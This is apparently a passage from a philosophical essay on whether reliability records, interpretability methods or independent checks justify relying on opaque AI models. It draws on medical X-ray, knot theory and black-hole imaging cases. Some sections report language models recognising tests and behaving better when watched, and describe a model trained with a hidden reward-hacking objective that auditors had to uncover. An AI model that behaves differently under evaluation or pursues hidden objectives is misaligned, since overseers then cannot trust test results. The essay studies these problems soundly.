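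The standard example, from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, is Smith, who sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon. The process he used could be classed as perception, vision, or visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each type can have a different success rate. Baker-Hytch says that Conee and Feldman require any rule for choosing the type to be general, to lead to plausible conclusions about which beliefs are justified, and not to depend implicitly on some other theory, such as one about the strength of the believer's evidence.

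The choice of which cases to count makes a large difference in medicine. If three of every 1,000 patients have a tumour, a useless program that answers "no tumour" for every scan is right 99.7 per cent of the time. But if ten of those 1,000 scans show a dense shadow, including the three with tumours, the program is right for only 70 per cent of the scans with a shadow. If we count only the scan in front of the doctor, its accuracy is either 100 per cent or zero.

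Some reliabilists use psychology to decide which type of process produced a belief. The encyclopedia describes Jack Lyons's proposal that two beliefs come from the same type of process if the mind followed the same steps, with the same values for factors that systematically affect those steps, such as lighting. Others, including Erik Olsson, rely on the fact that ordinary people tend to give similar descriptions of how someone formed a belief. Neither approach distinguishes good from bad uses of a program very well. A doctor who accepts whatever the program reports goes through the same mental steps whether or not there is a shadow on the scan, and her colleagues would say in both cases that she believed the computer.

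Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman's view that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range of cases over which they measure reliability. Buijsman argues that the range can't include every possible input, because almost any image classifier fails on pure static or on vehicles in unusual positions. Some classifiers that recognise a school bus on its wheels classify an overturned one as a snowplough. He proposes to count only cases in which both the input and the content of the belief are similar to those in the actual case. Similar content means including cases where the program gives that answer and cases where it should have. In one of his examples, software that classified faces by gender was right about 99 per cent of the time for white men, but only 65 per cent for the group it served worst. On his proposal, a user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man's face but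 not about a face from that group.

The proposal also explains what is wrong with believing the useless program about a scan with a shadow, since the program is right about only 70 per cent of similar scans. The proposal does less well with the other 990 scans, because the program is always right about them even though its output doesn't depend on the scan. Buijsman adds that reliability mustn't be accidental, which might exclude this case, but he leaves a full account of accidental reliability to future work. He also requires a method to be reliable over a reasonably wide range of cases. Adding two whole numbers instead of multiplying them gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but we shouldn't call the method reliable on the basis of that case alone.

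It is less clear what makes two inputs similar. A doctor may regard two chest X-rays as almost identical even though only one has the hospital's marker in the corner. If the network relies on the marker, the scans differ in the feature that most affects its answer. Testers can discover this by adding and removing the marker, but only if they suspect that the network relies on it. To choose the right range of cases, they need to know something about what the network responds to.

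Baker-Hytch thinks that for some beliefs, no choice of type gives the right verdict. His example is a historian who concludes from chronicles, coins and a pamphlet that an ancient king freed a group of slaves. Doctors often reason in a similar way, weighing a network's score with symptoms, blood tests and the patient's history. They may never meet the same combination again, and the network's record covers only part of the evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Juan Comesaña replies that every theory of justified belief, not only reliabilism, has to say what a belief is based on, and that this raises much the same problem. Someone who checks a computation step by step relies on her own skill at checking, and the success rate of that skill also depends on which cases we count.

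### Credit from outside and errors inside

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three challenges to justifying reliance on opaque systems in this way. The first is about how warrant passes to a system and what earns it credit for reliability. The second is about whether features inside the system are indispensable to its reliability, and the third is about opacity regarding its errors.

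Much of what is supposed to warrant trust in a program is something that people do, such as reviewing code, consulting experts and debating results. But a careful team can still produce a bad program, so good practice doesn't guarantee a good program. A reliabilist can reply that good practice is still evidence of reliability. If half of all programs are reliable, and a review passes 90 per cent of the reliable ones and 10 per cent of the others, then 90 per cent of the programs that pass are reliable. If the review instead passes 60 per cent of the unreliable ones, only 60 per cent of the programs that pass are reliable. To know how strong the evidence is, someone therefore has to compare reviewers' verdicts with how the programs later performed. For a new kind of program, there may not yet be enough results to compare.

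The claim that inner features are indispensable is harder to dismiss. In one sense it is obviously true, because how well a program works depends on how it is built and what data it receives. But a person can be justified in relying on something without knowing what makes it work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane's research in 1971 explained how it relieves pain, and they had good evidence from their patients that it did. As with the thermometer, knowing how something works matters most when someone wants to go beyond the tested cases. A hospital can instead test the program on the new cases, if it has the time and enough patients. Durán's own indicators also cover some inner features, such as how programmers wrote the code.

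Errors can be opaque because nobody notices them or because nobody can explain them. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a tumour. The network flags 180 patients, including 90 of those with tumours, and doctors take biopsies only from the patients it flags. They will learn that half of the positive results are right, but the ten missed tumours won't appear in the network's record unless those patients come back ill. If the hospital also followed up 1,000 of the other 9,820 patients, chosen at random, it would find about one missed tumour on average and have a 34 per cent chance of finding none. Testing can therefore reveal some unnoticed errors, but it requires many patients and a second method of finding out who has a tumour. In some research, there may be no second method yet.

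When people notice an error, they may still not know which other outputs to doubt, because that depends on the cause. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when deep learning goes wrong, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". The fault may lie in the program, in the method or in a changed environment. If the network missed a tumour because the scan was blurred, doctors should distrust its answers about other blurred scans. If it missed the tumour because the marker was absent, they should distrust its answers at every hospital that doesn't use the marker. Further tests can distinguish between these explanations once someone has thought of them.

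### Models that respond to being tested

All of these objections assume that a program given similar inputs behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that this isn't always true of advanced language models. Some models distinguish test scenarios from ordinary use far better than chance, and some state in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when there were signs of a test, and misbehaved more after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising one. The effects differ between models and tests, and a model may mention that it is probably in a test without behaving any differently as a result.

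Even a simple program with no intentions can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers built this in deliberately, but a language model might acquire a similar pattern in training if the training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests and rarely covers others.

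We can adjust the 3/n bound for this. Let f be the failure rate in ordinary use, and let r be the share of tests that the model recognises. In the worst case, it never fails in a test that it recognises, so the chance of seeing a failure in one test is (1 − r)f. After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate in use becomes

f ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 tests, only 300 provide evidence, and the bound rises from one failure in 1,000 uses to one in 100. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, only three tests remain and the bound is useless. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if some of them go unrecognised. If nobody knows r, the clean record gives no bound.

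Reliabilism can survive this. If a model behaves badly in use, it is unreliable in use, and people are unjustified in believing its outputs whatever its test results were. An externalist like Goldman could say that some users of such a model are justified and others aren't, but the users would have no way of telling which group they were in.

Better tests can restore some of the lost evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen cars on the road, where the software wasn't in test mode, and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. Similarly, evaluators can replay requests from real users or monitor a sample of a model's actual work. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if a single failure would be catastrophic. Evaluators who replay requests need to know whether the model still detects that it is being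 tested, which it could do without mentioning it in its output.

### Where testing is not enough

Better testing can deal with an objection if people can include the relevant conditions in a test, recognise a failure and collect enough results in time. It can therefore deal with the objections raised by Ariane 5, the new scanner and most updates, and with doubts about whether reviewers pick out good programs. It can also deal with the generality problem when people already know which groups of cases to separate. Rare but grave errors may need another safeguard, such as a second check before anyone acts on an output, because even three million tests without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of one in a million uses.

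The case for looking inside a model is strongest when one of those requirements fails. Testers may not have thought of the condition that matters, as with Kathryn's pets or the marker on the X-rays. They may have no independent way to tell whether an output is wrong. Or the model may distinguish tests from real use, so that a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In these cases, it might be enough to know whether the score depends on the marker, or whether something in the model that distinguishes tests from real use also changes its behaviour. Testers would not need to survey the whole computation, contrary to the sceptical argument.

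## Whether interpretability can justify reliance on a model

Staff at the hospital might inspect the X-ray network to find out whether it relies on the marker. If they found that it responds to the lungs and ignores the marker, they would seem to have a better reason to rely on it than its test results alone provide. Vandenburgh (2023) argues for this in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. He thinks that a reliable algorithm can fail to give its users knowledge, and that inspection can help to reveal when this happens.

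### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and she formed it by a method that usually works. But she doesn't know the time, because she would have believed the same thing a minute later. Vandenburgh explains this with the safety condition, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. For the output of an algorithm, the condition comes to this:

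An algorithm's output in a given situation is safe if and only if that output is true in every sufficiently similar situation where the algorithm gives the same output.

Here d measures how different two situations are, and ε sets how different they can be and still count as similar.

Suppose the X-ray network flags a patient who has a tumour and whose scan carries the marker. If the network relies on the marker, it would also have flagged him had he been seriously ill with something else instead, so its output is true but unsafe. Someone who knows which features the network uses can look for similar situations where it would be wrong and test it on them.

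Comparing two images isn't enough to tell how similar the situations behind them are. As Vandenburgh points out, moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in the world, but it can alter most of the pixels. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, although a lot would have to change for that to happen. So someone has to judge which situations are similar, and the need for this judgment was also a difficulty for Buijsman's version of reliabilism.

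Vandenburgh concludes that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are true. He relies on the principle that people should believe only what they know, and supports it with a legal example in which a court can't hold a bus company liable for a crash just because the company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The principle is more plausible for verdicts than for medical decisions like ordering a biopsy, because a doctor can have good reason to order one without knowing that there is a tumour.

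A reliabilist can also accept much of what Vandenburgh says about safety. If reliability is a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and the range includes similar situations that haven't occurred, many unsafe networks will be unreliable too. The two views differ over Vandenburgh's example of a classifier that recognises gulls by the water behind them. It may be right almost every time in nature, but it would call a warbler in front of water a gull. For someone counting gulls on a coast with very few warblers, the reliabilist seems right to call the classifier reliable. If she uses it at a zoo, where other birds may be in front of water, she needs to know that it recognises gulls by their background.

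Inspection can also suggest a problem where none exists. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report x, where x and y are each 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. A method that lists influential features could reasonably include y when both inputs are 1, although y never changes the output. He concludes that interpretation may offer only "defeasible evidence" of a problem, which further evidence can override.

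### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who developed LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum, studied whether explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong feature. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

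The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, all correct except for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the same photos with the parts that LIME identified as influential, and repeated the questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

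The study shows that explanations can help people find a fault that many would otherwise miss. But the same people answered twice, so some may have changed their minds just because they had longer to think. The study also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so the results could have looked the same if explanations made people suspicious of every model.

Another experiment in the paper partly makes up for this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. They trained one on data that included details such as email headers and authors' names, and the other on data from which they had removed many of these details.

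| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who weren't machine learning experts and showed them explanations of a few answers from each of two classifiers, with at most six words highlighted per answer. Most of them picked the better classifier, even though the worse one had scored higher on the original test. General suspicion of models can't explain their success, because they had to choose between two. Still, it took a test on new web pages to establish which classifier was better. The explanations let people predict the result of that test without running it, which is useful when nobody has the new data yet.

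### Evidence that connects a model with the world

The students could see that snow was the wrong feature because they already knew that snow isn't part of a wolf. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues more generally that how much scientists can understand with a model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty" rather than by the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. She contrasts a network that identifies skin cancer from photos with one that supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are opaque, but dermatologists have long had evidence that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, and there is no comparable body of evidence about faces and sexual orientation.

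Sullivan is writing about understanding, but her point also applies to reliance. It explains why Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces would remain doubtful even if someone traced every step of its computation. But it doesn't make inspection unnecessary. Evidence that a certain kind of shadow indicates a tumour supports the X-ray network's scores only if the network responds to such shadows rather than to the marker. So anyone who appeals to background knowledge needs a reason to think the model uses the features that knowledge is about. Inspecting the model can provide such a reason, and so can testing it with those features altered.

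### Circularity, regress and other ways to the same end

Durán objects that it is circular to justify a network's output by its inner functions, because those functions produced the output. By his definition of "justification by transparency", a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reasons to believe that account.

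He is right to reject it on that definition. When the last weight of the exclusive-or network is −1, anyone can trace how the network arrives at 1 for the inputs (1, 1), but the answer is still wrong. A defender of inspection can instead require that the path be one that tends to lead to true answers, and use knowledge from outside the network to show that it is. A mathematician who checks a proof also examines the steps that produced the conclusion, and this isn't circular, because she has her own grounds for accepting each step.

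Durán's example doesn't fit his charge very well either. He says that Wu and Zhang relied on inner functions when they cited the area under the curve for their classifier, but that figure comes from comparing outputs with labels, which doesn't require looking inside the model. He also concedes most of what defenders of inspection need when he allows, in a footnote, that someone who uses post-hoc explanations could identify features that refer to knowledge of the subject, and so have grounds for claims about justification.

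A regress is a more serious worry. LIME is itself a program, so a doctor who relies on its explanations needs a reason to trust LIME. If the reason is that another program explains LIME, she needs a reason to trust that program too.

One way to stop the regress is to test the explaining tool on models that people already understand. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers that used at most ten features for any one answer, and LIME consistently found more than 90 per cent of the features that mattered. But these were simple models, and a deep network might differ from them in important ways. Someone can also design a model to mislead the tool. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but gave harmless outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and a similar method use.

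Another way is to use the explanation only as a suggestion of what to test. If LIME highlights the marker, the hospital can run the model on scans with the marker edited out, and the staff don't have to trust LIME to believe the result. This works better for finding faults than for reassurance, because if LIME highlights only the lungs, the staff don't learn what else to remove.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) objects that the idea of interpretability is unclear, and that people want it for the sake of other things, such as justified belief or the detection of discrimination, which they can often get by other means. Testing a model on edited scans is one such means, but it helps only if someone already suspects the marker. In the husky study, 12 of the 27 students thought of the background before seeing an explanation, and at least 13 others did so only afterwards. Krishnan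 is right that interpretability matters as a means, so its value depends on whether a given method provides correct information about the model.

### Scores that mislead

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number that is meant to show its contribution to an output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if the numbers φ for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

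φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f on the baseline.

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

The exclusive-or network shows how such numbers can mislead. For the inputs (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP turns the inputs on in every order and averages each input's effect on the output. Whichever input comes on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other brings it back to 0. Each input is first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Changing either input alone would change the output, but a user who saw these scores might conclude that neither input matters.

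A positive attribution can be misleading too. Suppose two banks each use a model that scores applicants only by their credit rating, and the baseline is a rating of 0. Both models give a score of 0 at a rating of 0 and a score of 1 at a rating of 10. In the first model the score rises steadily, while in the second it rises to 2 at a rating of 8 and then falls by 0.5 per point. For an applicant with a rating of 10, completeness requires the method to give the rating an attribution of 1 in both models. Yet if she improves her rating to 11, her score rises to 1.1 at the first bank and falls to 0.5 at the second.

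Suppose she has to decide from that number alone whether her bank's model is rising or falling, and she says "falling" with probability p. She is right with probability p if it is falling and 1 − p if it is rising. These add up to 1, and she would do just as well by ignoring the number and guessing with the same probability. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs of models with the same number but opposite behavior always exist when the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks normally are. Complete and linear methods therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

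Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by how well a user does on the worst model in the class, so their theorem doesn't show how informative the numbers are about the models that training usually produces. But they also report failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which looks only at inputs near the one in question. Such local methods can fail on questions about larger changes to the input.

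*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is critical of this result, calling it unsurprising that simple sums can't describe very complicated models. It gives a theorem that attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry almost the same information. Suppose the marker and the type of scanner nearly always go together. One network may rely mostly on the marker and an equally accurate one mostly on the scanner type. A ranking that is faithful to both networks must change from one to the other, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. A hospital that retrains its network could therefore see the explanations change while the accuracy stays the same.

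Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the marker, that means running the model on edited scans. Their advice supports Krishnan's view that other means can replace explanations, at least when someone has a definite question.

### Learning about the disease from the model

Scientists often want an explanation of a model to teach them about the world as well as the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation aren't enough for this. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its answers in the same way the phenomenon produces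 its outcomes.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out scans from the same sources as the training data, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Maps of the regions that influenced the output highlighted the lungs, the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is which. The maps were right about the markers, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative scan changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But nothing in the maps distinguished the markers from real signs of disease. To tell them apart, the researchers needed to know where the scans had come from and what radiologists look for.

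Testing a network at new hospitals doesn't always reveal that it relies on something other than the disease. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital where anyone can test the network. A network that responds to posture will then give the same answers as one that responds to the disease. A sick patient who lay the way healthy patients do would distinguish the two, but no such patient turns up. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image, or find a ward that puts all patients in the same position, but only if they already know something about how posture and disease are related.

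Oh and Jin go further and imagine two models that are right in every possible case, only one of which works the way the disease does. A scientist who has that model and a faithful explanation of it will believe something true about the disease. With the other model, she would have had equally good results but believed something false. Oh and Jin infer that her results can't justify her belief, because they would be just as good if the belief were false.

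As a general rule, this would wrongly exclude inconclusive test results, which can justify a belief even though they could also occur if the belief were false. The argument is stronger if it is about which account of the disease the evidence favours. Both models would produce exactly the same record, so the record gives the scientist no reason to prefer one account to the other. Oh and Jin say this also applies to detailed accounts of a network's circuits, which provide more information about the network but not about the disease.

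Oh and Jin think explanations can still help people understand how the phenomenon could possibly work. If an explanation highlights a pattern that radiologists have never noticed, they have a hypothesis to investigate. Even this limited understanding requires some support from outside the model, such as existing theory or a way to test the idea. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, so their argument doesn't count against relying on the X-ray network's scores. But it does show that people need their own knowledge of the subject to judge a model by its explanations.

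### Checks on random networks

Mechanistic methods face a question of their own, which is whether they find what a network has learned or something that would be there anyway. Many of them use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activity x in one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern, each z is that pattern's strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. Researchers then label the patterns, much as Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features.

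*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied autoencoders to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote labels for 100 patterns from each autoencoder, then used them to judge which words in a text activated each pattern. In many settings, the labels did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They did little better than chance in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared.

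A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still passes on information about its input. If a pattern is active only on the word "Tuesday", the label "Tuesday" is correct whether or not the network has learned anything about days of the week. Heap and colleagues found signs that most patterns in the random networks were this simple. In later layers, the patterns became less tied to single words in the trained networks but not in the random ones. The gap between the scores was also wider for small models. So the patterns in trained networks may still be meaningful, but a high average score for labels is weak evidence about what a network has learned, and a researcher who finds that 90 per cent of an interpreter's labels are right may still know little about the computation.

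Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoders on artificial data that combined 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 active at a time. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real language models, four leading designs all reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the patterns, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. An autoencoder can thus reproduce a network's activity fairly well with mostly the wrong patterns. The patterns it misses are the rare ones, so it could fail to reveal a rare but dangerous behaviour.

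They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. The patterns these found were almost as easy to label as those from normal autoencoders (0.87 against 0.90) and worked slightly better for editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result matters more, because interventions are supposed to be the check that doesn't depend on trusting the tool. However, the partly random autoencoders could still learn. Training set their remaining parts freely, and one version let each pattern move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is considerable room.

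### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can also test inspection by hiding a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers gave a language model documents about made-up biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that this training hadn't covered. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

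Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much inspecting the weights contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers. One team's failure is limited evidence about what outside testing can achieve. Still, the audit shows that autoencoders can be useful despite the results on random networks. If a badly labelled pattern leads an auditor to the documents from which the model learned its objective, she can read them and doesn't need the label to be right.

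### Proofs that use a mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give inspection a larger role by using what they learn about a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right about 99.92 per cent of the time on average. A computer can prove a network's accuracy on this task by trying every possible input, because there are only about 16.8 million (64⁴). That would be impossible for larger networks and longer inputs.

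They found that one network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. It then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get. If the inputs are 3, 5, 9 and 10, the 10 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 9 about 22 per cent, so the network outputs 10. The order of the inputs makes almost no difference.

A proof can use these facts to cover many inputs at once. One of the proofs requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers, and the network's performance on the rest follows from those results.

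| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's parts and check a smaller set of inputs | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the researchers' account of the network is incomplete, and a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the account leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 100 small effects, each of which may add or subtract up to 0.1. If the effects are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their sum will usually be around 1 or less. But a proof has to allow for a sum as large as 10. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks, since such errors grow as they pass from one part of the network to the next.

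We can accept the proof without trusting the account of the mechanism. If the account is wrong, the proof will guarantee only a low accuracy, but the guarantee will still be true. This is the best available answer to the regress. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof of a higher accuracy.

Such a proof, like the one the Ariane software could have had, needs an exact definition of a right answer, so it couldn't establish that the X-ray network is right about tumours. It might establish something narrower, for example that changing the pixels in the corner of a scan can never change the score by more than 0.01. That would rule out reliance on a marker in that corner for every possible scan, including untested ones. Nobody in this literature has yet proved anything like this about a large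 network by explaining its mechanism.

### Two forecasts from within the field

Researchers disagree about how reliably inspection will find a model's problems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model before its release. He said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. A month later, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition and by then ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current approaches would not make either inspection or behavioral testing highly reliable, and that developers should use both within a larger set of safeguards.

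These positions are closer than the titles suggest. A method that detects most problems can still miss a deceptive model. Amodei was also describing a goal, while Nanda was saying what he expected. Amodei and Nanda differ more about how much can be concluded from an inspection that finds nothing. Nanda was doubtful because existing methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so researchers can't rule out that the important part is there. Korznikov and colleagues' results on rare patterns give this some support.

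Nanda and Amodei have both since put more weight on combining methods. In December 2025, Nanda's team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems where partial understanding would help. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still treated interpretability as important, but as one of several defences, alongside better training and monitoring. But developers can't count on all the other methods getting easier. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its models' written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring them.

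### How much an inspection can justify

Inspection can fully justify reliance on a model only if the account of its mechanism covers everything that could change the relevant outputs, and if people can show that those outputs are right. The small networks that Gross and colleagues studied come closest to meeting these conditions. People who have a proof about how such a network performs have surveyed something much shorter than the whole computation, and they don't need a record of past successes. Nobody has such an account of the X-ray network, and even with a complete one, people would need medical evidence to connect the mechanism with tumours.

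An inspection can also be one reliability indicator among others. Durán's account allows this, because his list of indicators is open and he never requires them to be conclusive. How much a clean inspection adds depends on how often the method would have found a fault if there were one. Suppose 1,000 networks have equally good test results, but 200 of them rely on a marker. A method that detects this fault in 80 per cent of those 200, and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other 800, will pass 760 networks, of which 40 rely on the marker. A clean inspection therefore lowers the chance of the fault from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the method detects only 30 per cent of the faulty networks, with the same false alarm rate, it passes 860, of which 140 are faulty, so the chance is still about 16 per cent.

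Even the weaker method can give people good reason to doubt a model. It raises the alarm for 60 of the faulty networks and 80 of the others, so only about 43 per cent of its alarms are right. But an alarm still more than doubles the probability that a network is faulty. In the husky study, the work on the Covid-19 networks and the audit, inspection gave people a reason for distrust that they could then confirm by other means. They need to confirm it because a feature can influence a model without ever making it wrong, as y did in Vandenburgh's example. If the hospital gets an alarm, it should test the network on a few hundred edited scans before deciding whether to stop using it.

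## Independent checks, and who must hold the justification

A doctor who gets a high score from the X-ray network can order a biopsy, which will show whether there is a tumour regardless of the network's record or inner workings. Duede (2022) argues that scientists often use neural networks this way, and that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook this use.

### Hypotheses that people test by other means

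Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they support it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its tail. Chemists could test the structure in the laboratory, so they didn't need to ask whether daydreams are reliable.

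One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected in 2021 that a knot's signature, a whole number σ that mathematicians calculate by algebra, was related to the geometry of the space around the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, well above chance. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions. Three numbers stood out, which together describe two geometric quantities, λ and μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. They made a conjecture about it, found knots that violated the conjecture, and revised it into a theorem that they could prove:

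|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot K, inj(K) is a measure of how narrow that space gets, and c is the same constant for every knot of the relevant kind. The network plays no part in the proof, so the theorem would be just as well supported if a programming error had produced the predictions.

A network can be useful for this purpose even if most of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 compounds would work as a drug, and a laboratory can test only 20. Picking 20 at random would find 0.2 working compounds on average. If five of a network's top 20 work, the network is 25 times better than chance, although nobody should believe any one of its suggestions before testing it.

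Duede accepts that opacity matters when people treat an output as a finding or base a high-stakes decision on it. In a separate article in *Synthese*, Duede (2022) argues that a model's past reliability can't by itself justify relying on it, so he can't appeal to computational reliabilism in those cases. Outputs from the same network can also fall on both sides of his distinction. A high score from the X-ray network leads to a biopsy, but a low score usually leads to no further test, so the doctor in effect treats the low score as a finding.

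Scientists can also put off the test for so long that it hardly tests the output. According to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, researchers mostly take the predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, at face value and use them in further modelling, such as the search for drugs, with experiments coming much later. If a drug then fails, the error may lie in the predicted shape or in any step between the prediction and the experiment. Zakharova still thinks that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, but she can't defend this by saying that it only suggests hypotheses.

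### An image with nothing to compare it to

Some results cannot be checked directly, the way a biopsy can check a diagnosis. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Nobody can go there to see whether the image is accurate. The telescopes sample only a small part of the radio waves, so very different images fit the data. Imaging software selects among them using assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be.

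Doboszewski and Elder describe how the astronomers checked their images by using several imaging programs, each with many settings. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the astronomers sorted the images into four groups, three with a ring and one without. They accepted the ring, but not the positions of the bright spots on it, which varied with the program and the settings. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers could add opaque machine learning methods to these programs, but should trust them only where other methods provide an independent check. Given such a check, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the machine learning methods interpretable.

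Agreement between programs is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three programs produces a false ring in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, all three will do so together in only one case in 1,000. But if all three depend on the same simulation, and a flaw in it produces a false ring in 5 per cent of cases, they will all show a false ring in at least one case in 20.

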